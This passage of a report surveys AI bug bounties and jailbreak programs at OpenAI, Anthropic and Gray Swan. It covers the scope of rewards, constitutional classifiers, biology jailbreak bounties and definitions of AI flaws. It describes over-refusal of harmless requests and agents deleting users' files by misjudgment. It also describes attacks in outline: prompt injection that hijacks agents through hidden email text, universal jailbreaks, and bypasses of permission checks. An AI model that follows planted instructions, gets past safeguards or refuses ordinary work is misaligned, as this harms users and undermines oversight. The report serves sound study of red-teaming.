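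When OpenAI joined the White House commitments in July 2023, its bug bounty had already covered ChatGPT for three months, which satisfied a narrow reading of the fourth commitment. The broader reading also includes unsafe behaviors, and for those OpenAI had a reporting form but no reward.

The 2023 rules also forbade researchers from publishing the vulnerabilities they submitted. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, called this "shortsighted" in TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd*. She argued that the best researchers refuse to sign such agreements for pay that isn't guaranteed, and that the public should know about any problems OpenAI chooses not to fix. OpenAI declined to comment. The ban applied to submissions to the program, so it presumably did not cover jailbreaks, which the program did not accept. Someone who found a new jailbreak could get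 public credit by posting it, without giving up a reward.

### The higher maximum of 2025

On March 26, 2025, OpenAI raised its top bug bounty reward from $20,000 to $100,000 for "exceptional and differentiated critical findings". It also offered temporary bonuses. Neowin's *OpenAI has just increased its bug bounty rewards five-fold to $100,000* reports that these ran until April 30 and applied to access-control flaws, which let people reach data or functions they aren't permitted to use.

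The higher maximum reward applied to security research on OpenAI's infrastructure and products, but not to model behavior. By then the company had released agents that could browse the web and fill in forms for a user. OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025), the post that announced the increase, names prompt injection as a threat to these agents. The defenses it describes are mostly internal, such as better training methods and monitoring of what agents do.

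Outsiders who wanted to work on prompt injection could apply for a research grant instead. Over two years, OpenAI had reviewed more than a thousand applications to its Cybersecurity Grant Program and funded 28 projects. It now asked for proposals on agent security and on stopping models from revealing private training data. Grants suit teams with a research plan but do little for someone who happens to discover that a web page can take over an agent, which is the kind of discovery bounties are meant to reward.

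### What the Safety Bug Bounty covers

OpenAI (2026) opened its Safety Bug Bounty on March 25, 2026. The program accepts reports of issues that pose "meaningful abuse and safety risks" even if they do not count as security vulnerabilities. Its three categories are agentic risks, OpenAI's proprietary information, and the integrity of accounts and the platform.

OpenAI's program covers agentic risks in products including the Atlas browser, the coding agent Codex, the web-browsing agent Operator, and Connectors, which link ChatGPT to other services, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. OpenAI accepts reports of hijacking, where an attacker's text takes control of a victim's agent and makes it leak sensitive information or do something harmful. The same text may work on one attempt and fail on the next, so researchers must repeat the attack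 and show that it works at least 50% of the time. For example, an email that made an agent forward its owner's mailbox in ten of twenty trials would meet the threshold.

OpenAI also accepts reports of an agent performing a forbidden action on OpenAI's own website "at scale". An agent that registered hundreds of accounts there might be an example. If it did the same on another company's website, the researcher would have to report it under a broader rule covering any other "potentially harmful action" by an agent. For these reports, OpenAI requires evidence of "plausible and material harm".

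OpenAI's announcement doesn't define "plausible" or "material." Presumably, a plausible harm is one that could happen in ordinary use, and a material harm is one serious enough to matter, such as lost money. An agent that sends all the money in a user's bank account to the wrong person would probably qualify, while one that orders an item in the wrong color probably wouldn't.

The broader rule does not mention an attacker. If an agent deleted a user's files because it misjudged a request, Google would probably treat this as an alignment issue and ask the user to send feedback. Under OpenAI's wording, a researcher who could reproduce the deletion and show the damage could claim a reward. SecurityWeek also reports that the rules cover design and implementation issues that could lead to material harm, which fits this reading. Among the rules of the three companies' public programs, this one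 comes closest to rewarding reports of the "unsafe behaviors" in the White House text, though it covers only agents' actions, not dangerous answers from chatbots.

Many agents reach other applications through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to services such as email, databases and file storage. Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* explains that OpenAI wants to know how someone could trick or bypass these connections, for example to act through another person's account. Researchers must obey the terms of service of any outside company involved, because OpenAI can permit tests on its own agent but not attacks on another company's service.

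OpenAI pays for reports of model output that reveals proprietary information "related to reasoning", and of flaws that expose other proprietary information. Its reasoning models work through a problem in text before they answer, and the company normally shows users only a summary of that text. A competitor could train its own model on the full text.

This category protects OpenAI's business more than anyone's safety. It is also an exception to the usual rule that problems confined to a user's own session don't qualify for a reward. Getting ChatGPT to print its hidden reasoning or a recipe for poison affects no other user's account, but OpenAI will consider a reward only for the hidden reasoning.

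In the account and platform integrity category, researchers can report ways to bypass the controls that stop automated programs from posing as people, manipulate the signals OpenAI uses to decide whether to trust an account, or evade a suspension or ban. These flaws matter for safety because a ban achieves little if a scammer can return the same day with new accounts. They resemble the abuse risks in Google's older program.

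Quinn also says the safety program rewards reports of access to features and data beyond a user's permissions. According to OpenAI's announcement, however, those reports go to the security bounty. Under this division, the safety program covers ways to avoid a ban but not ways to use a paid feature without paying, which are security issues.

OpenAI may also reward flaws outside the three categories, case by case, if they create a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". In 2023 OpenAI had excluded model safety issues on the grounds that they were not discrete and directly fixable, and this clause lets it reward those that are. For example, suppose ChatGPT's safety checks failed whenever a user uploaded a request as an image. OpenAI could run the same checks on text in images, and a researcher could test whether the change worked. A general tendency to give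 bad medical advice would be more dangerous to more people, but no single fix would remove it.

### Jailbreaks stay out

OpenAI says that jailbreaks are out of scope for the safety program. It runs separate private campaigns on particular harms, including biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and researchers have to apply to take part.

The announcement is less clear about whether a jailbreak with a serious, demonstrable impact is eligible. Its flat statement about jailbreaks suggests that it is not. But the announcement also rules out "general content-policy bypasses without demonstrable safety or abuse impact", such as getting a model to use rude language or give information anyone could easily find with a search engine, so a reader could conclude that more serious jailbreaks are eligible.

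Someone who gets instructions for a nerve agent in an ordinary chat would therefore probably receive no reward from OpenAI's public program, as at Google and Microsoft. They could try the case-by-case clause, but they would have to identify a specific fix and show a direct path to "user harm", even though the likely victims of a nerve agent are people other than the user. OpenAI might make an exception for something so serious, but its rules give little reason to expect one.

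Hidden text that makes an assistant show its user a fraudster's bank account number fits OpenAI's rules more clearly than Microsoft's, because an attacker has hijacked the victim's agent and the victim could lose money. It is still unclear whether displaying a false number counts as a "harmful action", but there would be little doubt if the agent also made the payment.

### What a safety report can earn

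The maximum safety reward is $7,500. Both Quinn and SecurityWeek, which reports the program's rules on Bugcrowd, give this figure. Gend's *OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty* cites unnamed public reporting of up to $100,000 for critical findings, but Quinn gives that amount as the maximum for the security program. The figures were probably mixed up because the programs have similar names and share a platform.

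To earn $7,500, a researcher must report a severe issue that is consistently reproducible and include clear recommendations for fixing or limiting it. Requiring recommendations is demanding because the company normally works out the fix. An outsider cannot see how OpenAI trained a model or what checks run behind it, so the best advice they can give will often be to change the product, for example by requiring the user's approval before an agent sends email. OpenAI has discretion over the final amount.

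OpenAI's $7,500 reward for reporting an email attack that exposes a user's mailbox is slightly less than the $8,000 Microsoft's Copilot bounty offers for a critical prompt injection, and half the $15,000 Google offers for reporting a way to steal sensitive data through Gmail.

Early payments were much smaller. In the first few days OpenAI rewarded two safety reports, with an average of $500, according to Quinn. Two reports are too few to show what OpenAI usually pays for safety findings. The security bounty's average reward was also low, at $590.95 over the previous three months. When the safety program launched, Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* reported that the security bounty had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities since April 2023, which is about a dozen a month.

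Staff from both programs sort the reports and may move one to the other program, depending on its scope and which team owns the problem. This keeps researchers from losing a reward because they picked the wrong form. However, the company's choice of program can also change the reward, and OpenAI did not announce whether a report that moves keeps its original reward range.

### The increase of November 2026

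By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's security rewards had begun to look low. In September, Kanchwala's *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems* described how Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini combined two flaws to get into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and an internal code repository. They spent just under $3,000 on the AI models that helped them, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. That was the top of the ordinary range for the most serious flaws in 2023, which suggests that the fivefold rise of 2025 had little effect on rewards for findings below the "exceptional" level. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità*, an Italian report, said the firm Parameter Labs received $5,000 for a flaw that let outsiders read private chats, and called OpenAI's rewards rather low compared with its competitors'.

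In early November OpenAI raised its bug bounty payouts. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, the midpoint of the payout range for findings of medium severity or above has, on average, more than quadrupled. An ordinary critical vulnerability in a core product such as ChatGPT, Codex or the developer platform can now earn up to $30,000. The base maximum for exceptional critical findings is still $100,000, set in 2025, but bonuses can bring the total to about $172,000.

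Punto Informatico shows how the bonuses combine. OpenAI multiplies the base reward by 1.30 if the flaw is in a recently launched feature and by 1.15 if the report is of high quality. A third bonus depends on the researcher's level in a five-tier loyalty program. In the example, an exceptional flaw in ChatGPT earns a researcher in the top tier $171,925, which implies a loyalty multiplier of 1.15:

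$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925

Few people will meet all these conditions. A newcomer with no loyalty bonus would earn at most $115,000 for an equally good report on an exceptional flaw in an older feature.

The new ranges also apply to reports that were awaiting a decision, and OpenAI pays the difference on bounties it awarded in the 30 days before the announcement. The three researchers who broke into the employee accounts seem to have missed the increase, since the press had reported their $6,500 reward in September.

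OpenAI does not appear to have raised its rewards for safety reports. Pogorelec describes an increase in security bounties, and Punto Informatico identifies the program as the Security Bug Bounty. Neither mentions the safety program, so the most recent known maximum for a safety report is still the $7,500 from March 2026.

| | Security Bug Bounty | Safety Bug Bounty |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | April 2023 | March 2026 |
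| Main subjects | Vulnerabilities in OpenAI's products and infrastructure | Harmful actions by agents, leaks of proprietary information, evasion of account controls |
| Jailbreaks | Out of scope under the 2023 rules | Out of scope |
| Average reward, early 2026 | $590.95 over three months | $500 for the first two rewards |
| Maximum base reward | $30,000 for ordinary critical findings, $100,000 for exceptional ones | $7,500 |
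| Maximum with bonuses | About $172,000 | No bonuses reported |
| Change in November 2026 | Midpoints more than quadrupled on average | None reported |

An ordinary critical security finding can now earn four times as much as the best safety report, so researchers have good reason to present what they find as a security vulnerability where they can. Someone who hijacks an agent and reads a stranger's messages might argue that this is unauthorized access to data, which belongs in the security program. That argument would be much harder to make about an agent that destroys its own user's files with no attacker involved.

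## What happens when companies pay for jailbreaks?

OpenAI keeps jailbreaks out of its public bounties, but in a private program it offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic has offered up to $26,000 on similar terms. Both companies write a fixed list of forbidden questions, decide how detailed an answer must be to count, and ask a group of outsiders, usually invited, to defeat a particular safeguard. Anthropic has published the most about the results. In its first two tests, participants spent more than 6,000 hours trying, and one team found a universal jailbreak.

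### How the exam works

A company that paid for every harmful answer would never run out of reports, because users can rephrase a request in countless ways. Staff would also have to judge whether each answer was dangerous and correct, and they couldn't safely test instructions for making something like a nerve agent. If the company pays only for answers to a fixed list of questions, it knows in advance what a dangerous answer to each one contains, so it can grade attempts quickly and ignore everything else.

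Anthropic automated the grading for a public challenge in February 2025. It identified details that recurred when an internal model without safeguards answered the same questions. A participant's answer earned points for containing those details and needed three to six points to pass, depending on the question, according to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025).

The companies ask for universal jailbreaks because they expect attackers to need many answers from a model. Anthropic assumes that a non-expert trying to make a weapon would need dozens over weeks or months, so a trick that works on one question is of little use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) makes a similar argument about biological and chemical weapons. Someone who got a model to explain one step in making a nerve agent would therefore fail the bounty's test, however good the explanation was.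 Anthropic admits that it has less protection against threats that need only a little guidance, but considers those threats less likely.

### Anthropic's first test

In August 2024, Anthropic announced a new bounty program in *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*. The company already ran an invitation-only bounty for safety issues in its released models. Under the new program, it offered up to $15,000 for a novel universal jailbreak of a safeguard it had not yet deployed. It named cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons as areas of concern. Anthropic wrote that the program was in line with the White House commitments.

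The safeguard was a system of classifiers, additional language models that read what a user types and what the chatbot writes, and block dangerous material. Anthropic trained them on examples generated from a written "constitution" of allowed and forbidden content, which permits recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 of the 405 people the company invited spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to jailbreak a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by classifiers. To succeed, they had to get detailed answers to all ten questions about CBRN weapons with a single jailbreak, and nobody did. The paper of the same name, by Sharma and colleagues (2025), adds that the participants included professors, experienced contractors and motivated newcomers, and that Anthropic described the system's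 design to them, so ignorance of the design doesn't explain their failure.

But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost a lot to run. A chatbot that refused everything would have passed the same test, so a jailbreak bounty alone can't show that a safeguard is good. Anthropic then built a cheaper version that raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by only 0.38 percentage points. In an automated test with 10,000 synthetic attacks, 86% succeeded against the unprotected model and 4.4% against the protected one.

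### The public challenge of February 2025

From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to break a demonstration version. The challenge had eight questions, all about chemical weapons. Anthropic offered no prize at first, but on the third day it offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

The classifiers held for five days before four participants passed all eight questions on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had found a universal jailbreak, and that another had found a borderline one that needed considerable changes for some questions. It also paid the other two, who had won neither prize, which brought the total to $55,000. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* confirms that four teams shared this amount.

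Anthropic's count of 339 participants includes only people who got past the first question, so the success rate among everyone who tried must have been lower than four in 339.

The winners each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Anthropic later used the 50-hour figure to calculate that a skilled person who earned its top reward of $26,000 would make $520 an hour. But most people who try earn nothing. Participants in the February challenge spent about 3,700 hours in total, so the $55,000 works out to roughly $15 an hour.

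Anthropic also found that jailbroken answers usually contained fewer of the expected details than answers from a model without safeguards, and took this as a sign that jailbreaks make a model less capable. The evidence is weak. Participants moved on as soon as they passed a question, as Anthropic acknowledges, so they had no reason to look for a better answer. On one of the eight questions, the jailbroken answers scored higher, 4.8 points against 4.4.

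The automated grader also made mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic calculated that rerunning the grader properly would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of submissions. The company regraded the work of two people who had passed seven questions but not the eighth.

Two conditions made the challenge easier than a real attack. Participants learned at once whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could investigate suspicious accounts and block a new technique. But a real attacker can take longer than a week, and all the successes came in the last two days, so a longer challenge might well have produced more.

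### From test to permanent bounty

Anthropic (2025) opened another invitation-only program in May 2025, offering up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an updated classifier system on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The program, which ended on May 18, was a trial run for the release of Claude Opus 4 four days later. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training make CBRN weapons, so it released the model under stricter protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3.

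The published results are much less detailed than those of the February challenge. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says only that the bounty and other testing revealed "a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks", and that the company had found effective remedies. It doesn't give the number of participants or the amount paid.

On May 22 the participants moved to a continuing program that tests the classifiers on Opus 4 itself, with rewards from $1,500 to $26,000 depending on how universal a jailbreak is and how good the resulting answers are. Anthropic hopes to hear about jailbreaks that people might otherwise sell, share or keep to themselves. It also uses the bounty as an ongoing measure of how well its classifiers work. Software companies seldom treat the absence of bounty reports as evidence that a product is safe. That evidence is only as good as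 the effort participants put into finding jailbreaks, and Anthropic's two safety reports don't include the number of hours worked in this program.

Further testing exposed remaining weaknesses in the classifiers. Anthropic traced part of the problem to checking questions and answers separately. In the next version, Constitutional Classifiers++, one classifier reads both together. This cut the number of successful jailbreaks by more than half but raised computing costs by 50%. To reduce those costs, Anthropic added a cheap first check that uses Claude's internal signals as it processes a request, and only suspicious exchanges go to the more expensive stage. The finished system adds about 1% to computing costs, compared with 23.7% for the February 2025 version. Over a month of real use, it refused 0.05% of harmless requests.

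In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that testers made 198,000 attempts on the new system in more than 1,700 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. This is encouraging, but the testers spent less than half as long as the participants in the public challenge, who also had no success for five days. The paper credits HackerOne with supporting the human testers and thanks British and American government institutes for attacking various versions of the system.

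### What Anthropic's public bounty covers

Anthropic opened a public bounty on HackerOne on May 7, 2026, replacing its unpaid vulnerability disclosure program (Anthropic, 2026). Unlike the jailbreak programs on the same platform, the public bounty is limited by Anthropic's policy to vulnerabilities in "infrastructure and code". Jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) are out of scope. Anthropic asks people to report these by email and does not mention a reward.

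The policy is harder to apply to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which is supposed to ask permission before it runs certain commands. Anthropic welcomes reports of ways around this check, but it is working on a general fix and warns that it will probably close many of the reports as duplicates. This exclusion is narrower than Microsoft's clause on broad mitigations because it is limited to one feature and one project.

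Anthropic has a separate HackerOne program for jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5, a released model, to help with hacking. The announcement doesn't mention payment. Alongside the program, Anthropic published a draft scale that rates such jailbreaks from 0 to 4 based on how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task they work on, how much effort they take to use, and how easily an attacker could discover them. Staff can raise the resulting rating but not lower it.

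A jailbreak's rating on this scale can change even if the model doesn't. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else knew about it would have been severe, but it would now rate zero because ordinary security scanners detect the flaw.

Without a shared standard for success, people can disagree about whether a jailbreak happened. When a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs came from elsewhere and that the rest contained only general information from public sources, as Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek. 0DIN, which catalogs jailbreaks and sells security products, claimed that eleven techniques it already knew of had worked on Fable 5 within hours of the model's launch. 0DIN has a commercial interest in such claims,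 but it and Anthropic could both be right, because Anthropic's scale assigns zero to a jailbreak that produces only what existing tools can provide.

### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI opened its first biology bounty in July 2025, for ChatGPT Agent, and has repeated the format for later models.

| Announced | Model | Questions | Reward for a universal jailbreak | Reward for passing with several prompts |
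|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT Agent | Ten, on biology and chemistry | $25,000 | $10,000 |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | Ten, on biology and chemistry | $25,000 | $10,000 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 in the Codex desktop app | Five, on biology | $25,000, raised to $50,000 in July | Partial awards at OpenAI's discretion |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 and later models | A set biosafety challenge | $50,000 | Partial awards at OpenAI's discretion |

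In the first of these, OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), participants had to get all ten questions answered with one prompt, starting from a new chat. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) also required that the attempt not trigger the company's moderation, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept this condition. Under these terms, only the first successful universal jailbreak earned the full reward, so someone who came second after weeks of work would get only a partial award, if any.

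On July 9, 2026, OpenAI turned the GPT-5.5 program into a permanent private one and doubled the $25,000 reward (OpenAI, 2026). None of the four announcements says how many people took part in an earlier round or whether anyone won. OpenAI may have raised the reward because nobody had succeeded, or because someone had and it wanted more such reports.

OpenAI has published more about tests outside the bounty. It released GPT-5.6 on the day it announced the permanent program, after four private organizations had spent more than a month looking for universal jailbreaks. It says it dealt with all their findings before launch. The UK government's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in every round of its own tests, often within hours. The institute had help that an outside attacker would not have, including access to the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring system. OpenAI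 worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak, but the institute expects further testing to turn up similar ones. A researcher who found one of these hacking jailbreaks could not claim the $50,000, because the bounty covers only biology.

### Gray Swan's contests

Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, runs contests on its Arena platform in which people attack models from several developers for prize money. The platform opened in September 2024, and the first contest offered $40,000. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that contestants jailbroke models from every developer. Some Chinese open models were jailbroken within minutes, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's models usually lasted many hours but no more than about a day.

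OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind supported a 2025 contest on AI agents that offered $170,000 in prizes. Judges from the UK institute and its American counterpart reviewed the entries, according to Gray Swan (2025). The organizers also set aside $10,000 for "over-refusals", cases where a model turns down a harmless request, and $5,000 for people who had never broken a model in a contest, according to Gray Swan's rules. The over-refusal prizes address the weakness of Anthropic's first test, which offered no reward for showing that the classifiers blocked too much.

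In Gray Swan's next large contest, contestants had to use indirect prompt injection to hijack an agent without its user noticing. In *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, Dziemian (2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and that every model failed at least once. The full paper, by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, even though the result was unflattering to all three companies.

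In October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with a contest on the same subject. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the developer Reflection AI funded the $300,000 in prizes. Contestants attack agents in simulated environments, so a winning entry shows that a model will follow hidden instructions but doesn't identify a vulnerability in a live product. The developer still has to work out which of its products are exposed. Even so, sponsoring a contest arguably counts in part toward the fourth commitment, which allows contests as well as bounties.

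Attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, and Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do it. The most successful contestant on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne with a talent for tricking models. Gray Swan now offers beginners' challenges and training certificates to attract more people like the lawyer.

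### Who can take part, and what they can publish

All of Anthropic's universal jailbreak programs except the February 2025 challenge have required an invitation, as have OpenAI's biology bounties. Anthropic says a small group lets it refine its process and give timely feedback. That is a fair reason for a new program, but Anthropic's public challenge used an automated grader to give hundreds of people immediate feedback. OpenAI invites a vetted list of "trusted bio red-teamers" and considers applications from others. It doesn't explain the restriction, but it presumably wants to avoid encouraging strangers to practice extracting information about biological weapons.

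OpenAI's participants must also sign a non-disclosure agreement, which in the 2025 and April 2026 programs covered all prompts, model answers, findings and communications. Gray Swan imposes similar agreements in the private arenas it runs for AI developers. Secrecy is easier to justify here than for ordinary software, because others can immediately use a published universal jailbreak and the developer may not be able to block every variant. But OpenAI could publish the number of participants, hours and successes without helping attackers, as Anthropic did in February 2025. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell whether a safeguard held because it was strong or because few people tried to break it.

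### What the exams leave out

These bounties cover very few of the "unsafe behaviors" in the 2023 pledge. Anthropic states that its Level 3 protections are not meant to stop jailbreaks that aren't universal or address problems unrelated to CBRN weapons. At first, the protections covered only biological weapons. Anthropic says it wants to focus on the most likely routes to catastrophe, and a narrow filter also blocks fewer harmless requests. A researcher would therefore earn no reward for showing that a chatbot encourages a user's self-harm or gives worse advice to one ethnic group, even if they could reproduce the problem every time.

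Another difficulty is that Anthropic's early tests covered safeguards that were not yet in use, whereas the White House fact sheet justified outside reporting by pointing to problems that persist after a system's release. Anthropic tested early so that it could fix weaknesses before relying on the system. However, the classifiers it put into production were smaller than the ones in those tests and tuned to refuse fewer harmless requests, and Anthropic warns that they might be easier to break. This objection applies less to later programs. Anthropic's continuing bounty has tested deployed classifiers since May 2025, and OpenAI had already released ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 when it invited people to attack them.

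## Does model misbehavior count as a vulnerability?

The jailbreak bounties work because the company decides in advance what counts as a failure. Outside them, companies and researchers disagree about whether model misbehavior is a vulnerability. Under the definition most security teams use, it usually is not, but under newer definitions written with AI in mind, it is usually a flaw that someone should report. Companies that exclude misbehavior from their bounties also give practical reasons, such as the lack of a clear fix. Some of these reasons are good, but several would also rule out reports that the same companies pay for.

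### Vulnerability, flaw, hazard and incident

The usual security definition of a vulnerability comes from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalog that gives each known software vulnerability an ID. The definition covers problems that come from an exploitable weakness and damage confidentiality (secrets leak), integrity (someone changes data without permission) or availability (a service stops working). Bounty programs usually also require the attacker to reach something that belongs to another party.

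NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and releases models, applies this definition strictly. It argues that a model attacked through its inputs is still performing inference (producing output from an input) as designed. By this reasoning, if hidden text in an email makes an assistant leak the contents of a mailbox, the fault lies in the application that gave the assistant access, and any CVE number belongs to that application.

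Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* takes the opposite view. It argues that developers ship models with constraints on behavior, so bypassing those constraints is the AI equivalent of exploiting a vulnerability.

The two sides disagree about what a model is designed to do. A jailbroken model is working properly if it was designed to continue a text plausibly, but it has failed if it was designed to help users while refusing certain requests. NVIDIA's view is more convincing for a bare model that someone downloads and builds on than for a finished chatbot whose developer advertises its safeguards.

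Companies leave many clear vulnerabilities out of the CVE catalog, so CVE numbers cannot determine whether model misbehavior counts as one. OpenAI, for example, generally does not assign CVE numbers to issues on its own servers, so a serious security flaw in ChatGPT might never appear in the catalog.

In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) argue that the CVE definition leaves out much of what goes wrong with AI, including bias. They propose the term "flaw" for unexpected behavior "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design". The developer sets out the intent and scope in a model card, a public document that describes the model's purpose, expected performance and known limits. In one of their examples, a malware detector's maker promises that it will miss no more than 10% of malicious files. Missing a fifth of a large customer's malicious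 files would be a flaw in that detector, but missing a single virus would not.

This definition gives outsiders a firm standard to test against, but the developer sets that standard, so a company that promises little will have few flaws under it. Cattell and colleagues try to limit this with a "common use" clause, which makes problems with a use reportable once enough people use the model that way, even if the developer never claimed to support it.

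Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, define a flaw more broadly, as conditions or behaviors that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. Because the policy can be implicit, a chatbot that encourages suicide has a flaw even if the company never wrote a rule against it. But someone has to decide which policies are implicit, and Longpre and colleagues concede that defining a reportable flaw involves "normative choices about acceptable AI behavior".

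They also define an incident as a real event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation, and a hazard as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. Their definition of a vulnerability is almost identical to their definition of a hazard. The main difference is that security professionals say "vulnerability" and safety engineers say "hazard". Their reporting form instead separates the cases by whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it.

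A model that sometimes doubles the correct dose of a drug is a hazard in this sense. If a patient takes the double dose and falls ill, that is an incident. If an outsider can cause the error with hidden text, a security team would also call it a vulnerability. Other groups use the words differently. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium that builds AI tests, uses "hazard" to mean a category of harm, such as violent crime or self-harm.

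A harm-based definition would drop both the boundary and the policy. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes close to this by proposing that companies reward reports of almost anything that could cause substantial harm and that nobody could reasonably blame on simple user error. This definition is probably the closest to what the public cares about, but it is also the hardest to limit, because a model can contribute to harm even when it is working properly. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, compare this to a spell-checker, which nobody expects to refuse to correct an abusive letter.

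### The user's own session

Piao and colleagues studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and collected the reasons companies give for excluding model misbehavior. Google says it rejects jailbreaks because a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session".

There is good reason not to count a lot of bad output as a vulnerability. A user who persuades a chatbot to swear has received what they asked for. Security teams treat ordinary software the same way, since someone who changes a web page only in their own browser has not hacked the website.

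However, where a text appears does not determine who it hurts. A person who obtains instructions for a nerve agent is probably not the intended victim. Google partly answers this objection by separately excluding harmful uses that other tools already make possible. If the instructions are in any university library, the jailbreak adds little danger. This is a good reason to reject many jailbreaks, but not ones that yield dangerous information the public cannot easily find.

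A stolen list of passwords hurts nobody until someone logs in with it, yet companies pay well for reports of such lists. This makes the rule hard to defend on the grounds that the harm depends on someone choosing to make the weapon.

Google also pays for reports of some attacks that people carry out entirely from their own accounts. One example in Google's abuse rules is a social app that lets users check which of their contacts have joined. If the app does not limit lookups, a spammer can use this feature to build a large database of targets. This counts as an abuse risk because misuse at scale harms other people. A universal jailbreak for weapons information is similar, because people can use it from their own accounts in ways that harm others.

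### Output that varies

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, but Piao and colleagues report that Meta excludes AI issues that "cannot consistently be reproduced".

Engineers reasonably want reproducible reports, because they need to see a failure to diagnose it. A researcher who runs a prompt a thousand times and submits the single worst answer has shown very little. Cattell and colleagues point out that people expect machine learning systems to make mistakes. The maker of a spam filter learns almost nothing from one message that gets past it, and even thousands may call only for fresh training data. An easy method for getting any message past the filter is much more useful. Cattell and colleagues also note that some failures are unacceptable even once.

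Model misbehavior is hard to classify as a vulnerability because a model has no clear exploited and non-exploited states. It fails at some rate, whereas an attack on a server either exposes the password file or doesn't. This is a reason to measure the failure rate and assess how bad each failure is, but it doesn't justify ignoring all intermittent failures.

### The 50% threshold in numbers

OpenAI does use a rate, the 50% threshold for hijacked agents in its Safety Bug Bounty.

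Suppose an attack works 30% of the time. It fails the rule. But an attacker who makes ten independent attempts will fail all ten with a probability of only 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

or about 97%. Even much less reliable attacks become dangerous if the attacker can keep trying.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in ten attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of success |
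|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 5 |
| 30% | 97.2% | 9 |
| 5% | 40.1% | 59 |
| 1% | 9.6% | 299 |

These figures assume that the attempts are independent, which is often untrue. If a filter recognizes the hostile email, it will probably stop all ten copies, and a company may notice an attack after the first few failures. But an attacker can also email many people instead of retrying one. Someone who sends the email once to each of a thousand people, with a success rate of 30%, can expect about 300 victims.

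The threshold presumably exists to keep OpenAI's staff from spending time on flukes, but it saves them little work. To have a 95% chance of seeing an attack succeed at least once, they would need five attempts if it works 50% of the time and nine if it works 30% of the time. Replication becomes laborious only when the success rate is very low, and even then a script can do most of it.

Luck can also decide which reports pass, so two people could report the same flaw and get different answers. OpenAI's announcement does not set a number of trials. If a researcher runs ten, an attack with a true success rate of exactly 50% will succeed fewer than five times in about 38% of such tests, while one with a true rate of 30% will succeed at least five times in about 15% of them.

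*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* argues that the threshold is far too high because a terrorist group would need only one successful jailbreak. The paper is right that one would be enough, but the threshold does not apply to jailbreaks, which OpenAI excludes from the program however reliable they are.

The same post quotes more detailed program terms, under which OpenAI accepts "partial or probabilistic exploits" if the impact is high and the researcher can show that the result was not a fluke. An attack that empties people's mailboxes but works only 30% of the time might therefore still earn a reward. Weighing impact alongside reliability would be a better general rule than a fixed threshold. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* similarly defines risk as a combination of the likelihood of a harmful outcome and its severity.

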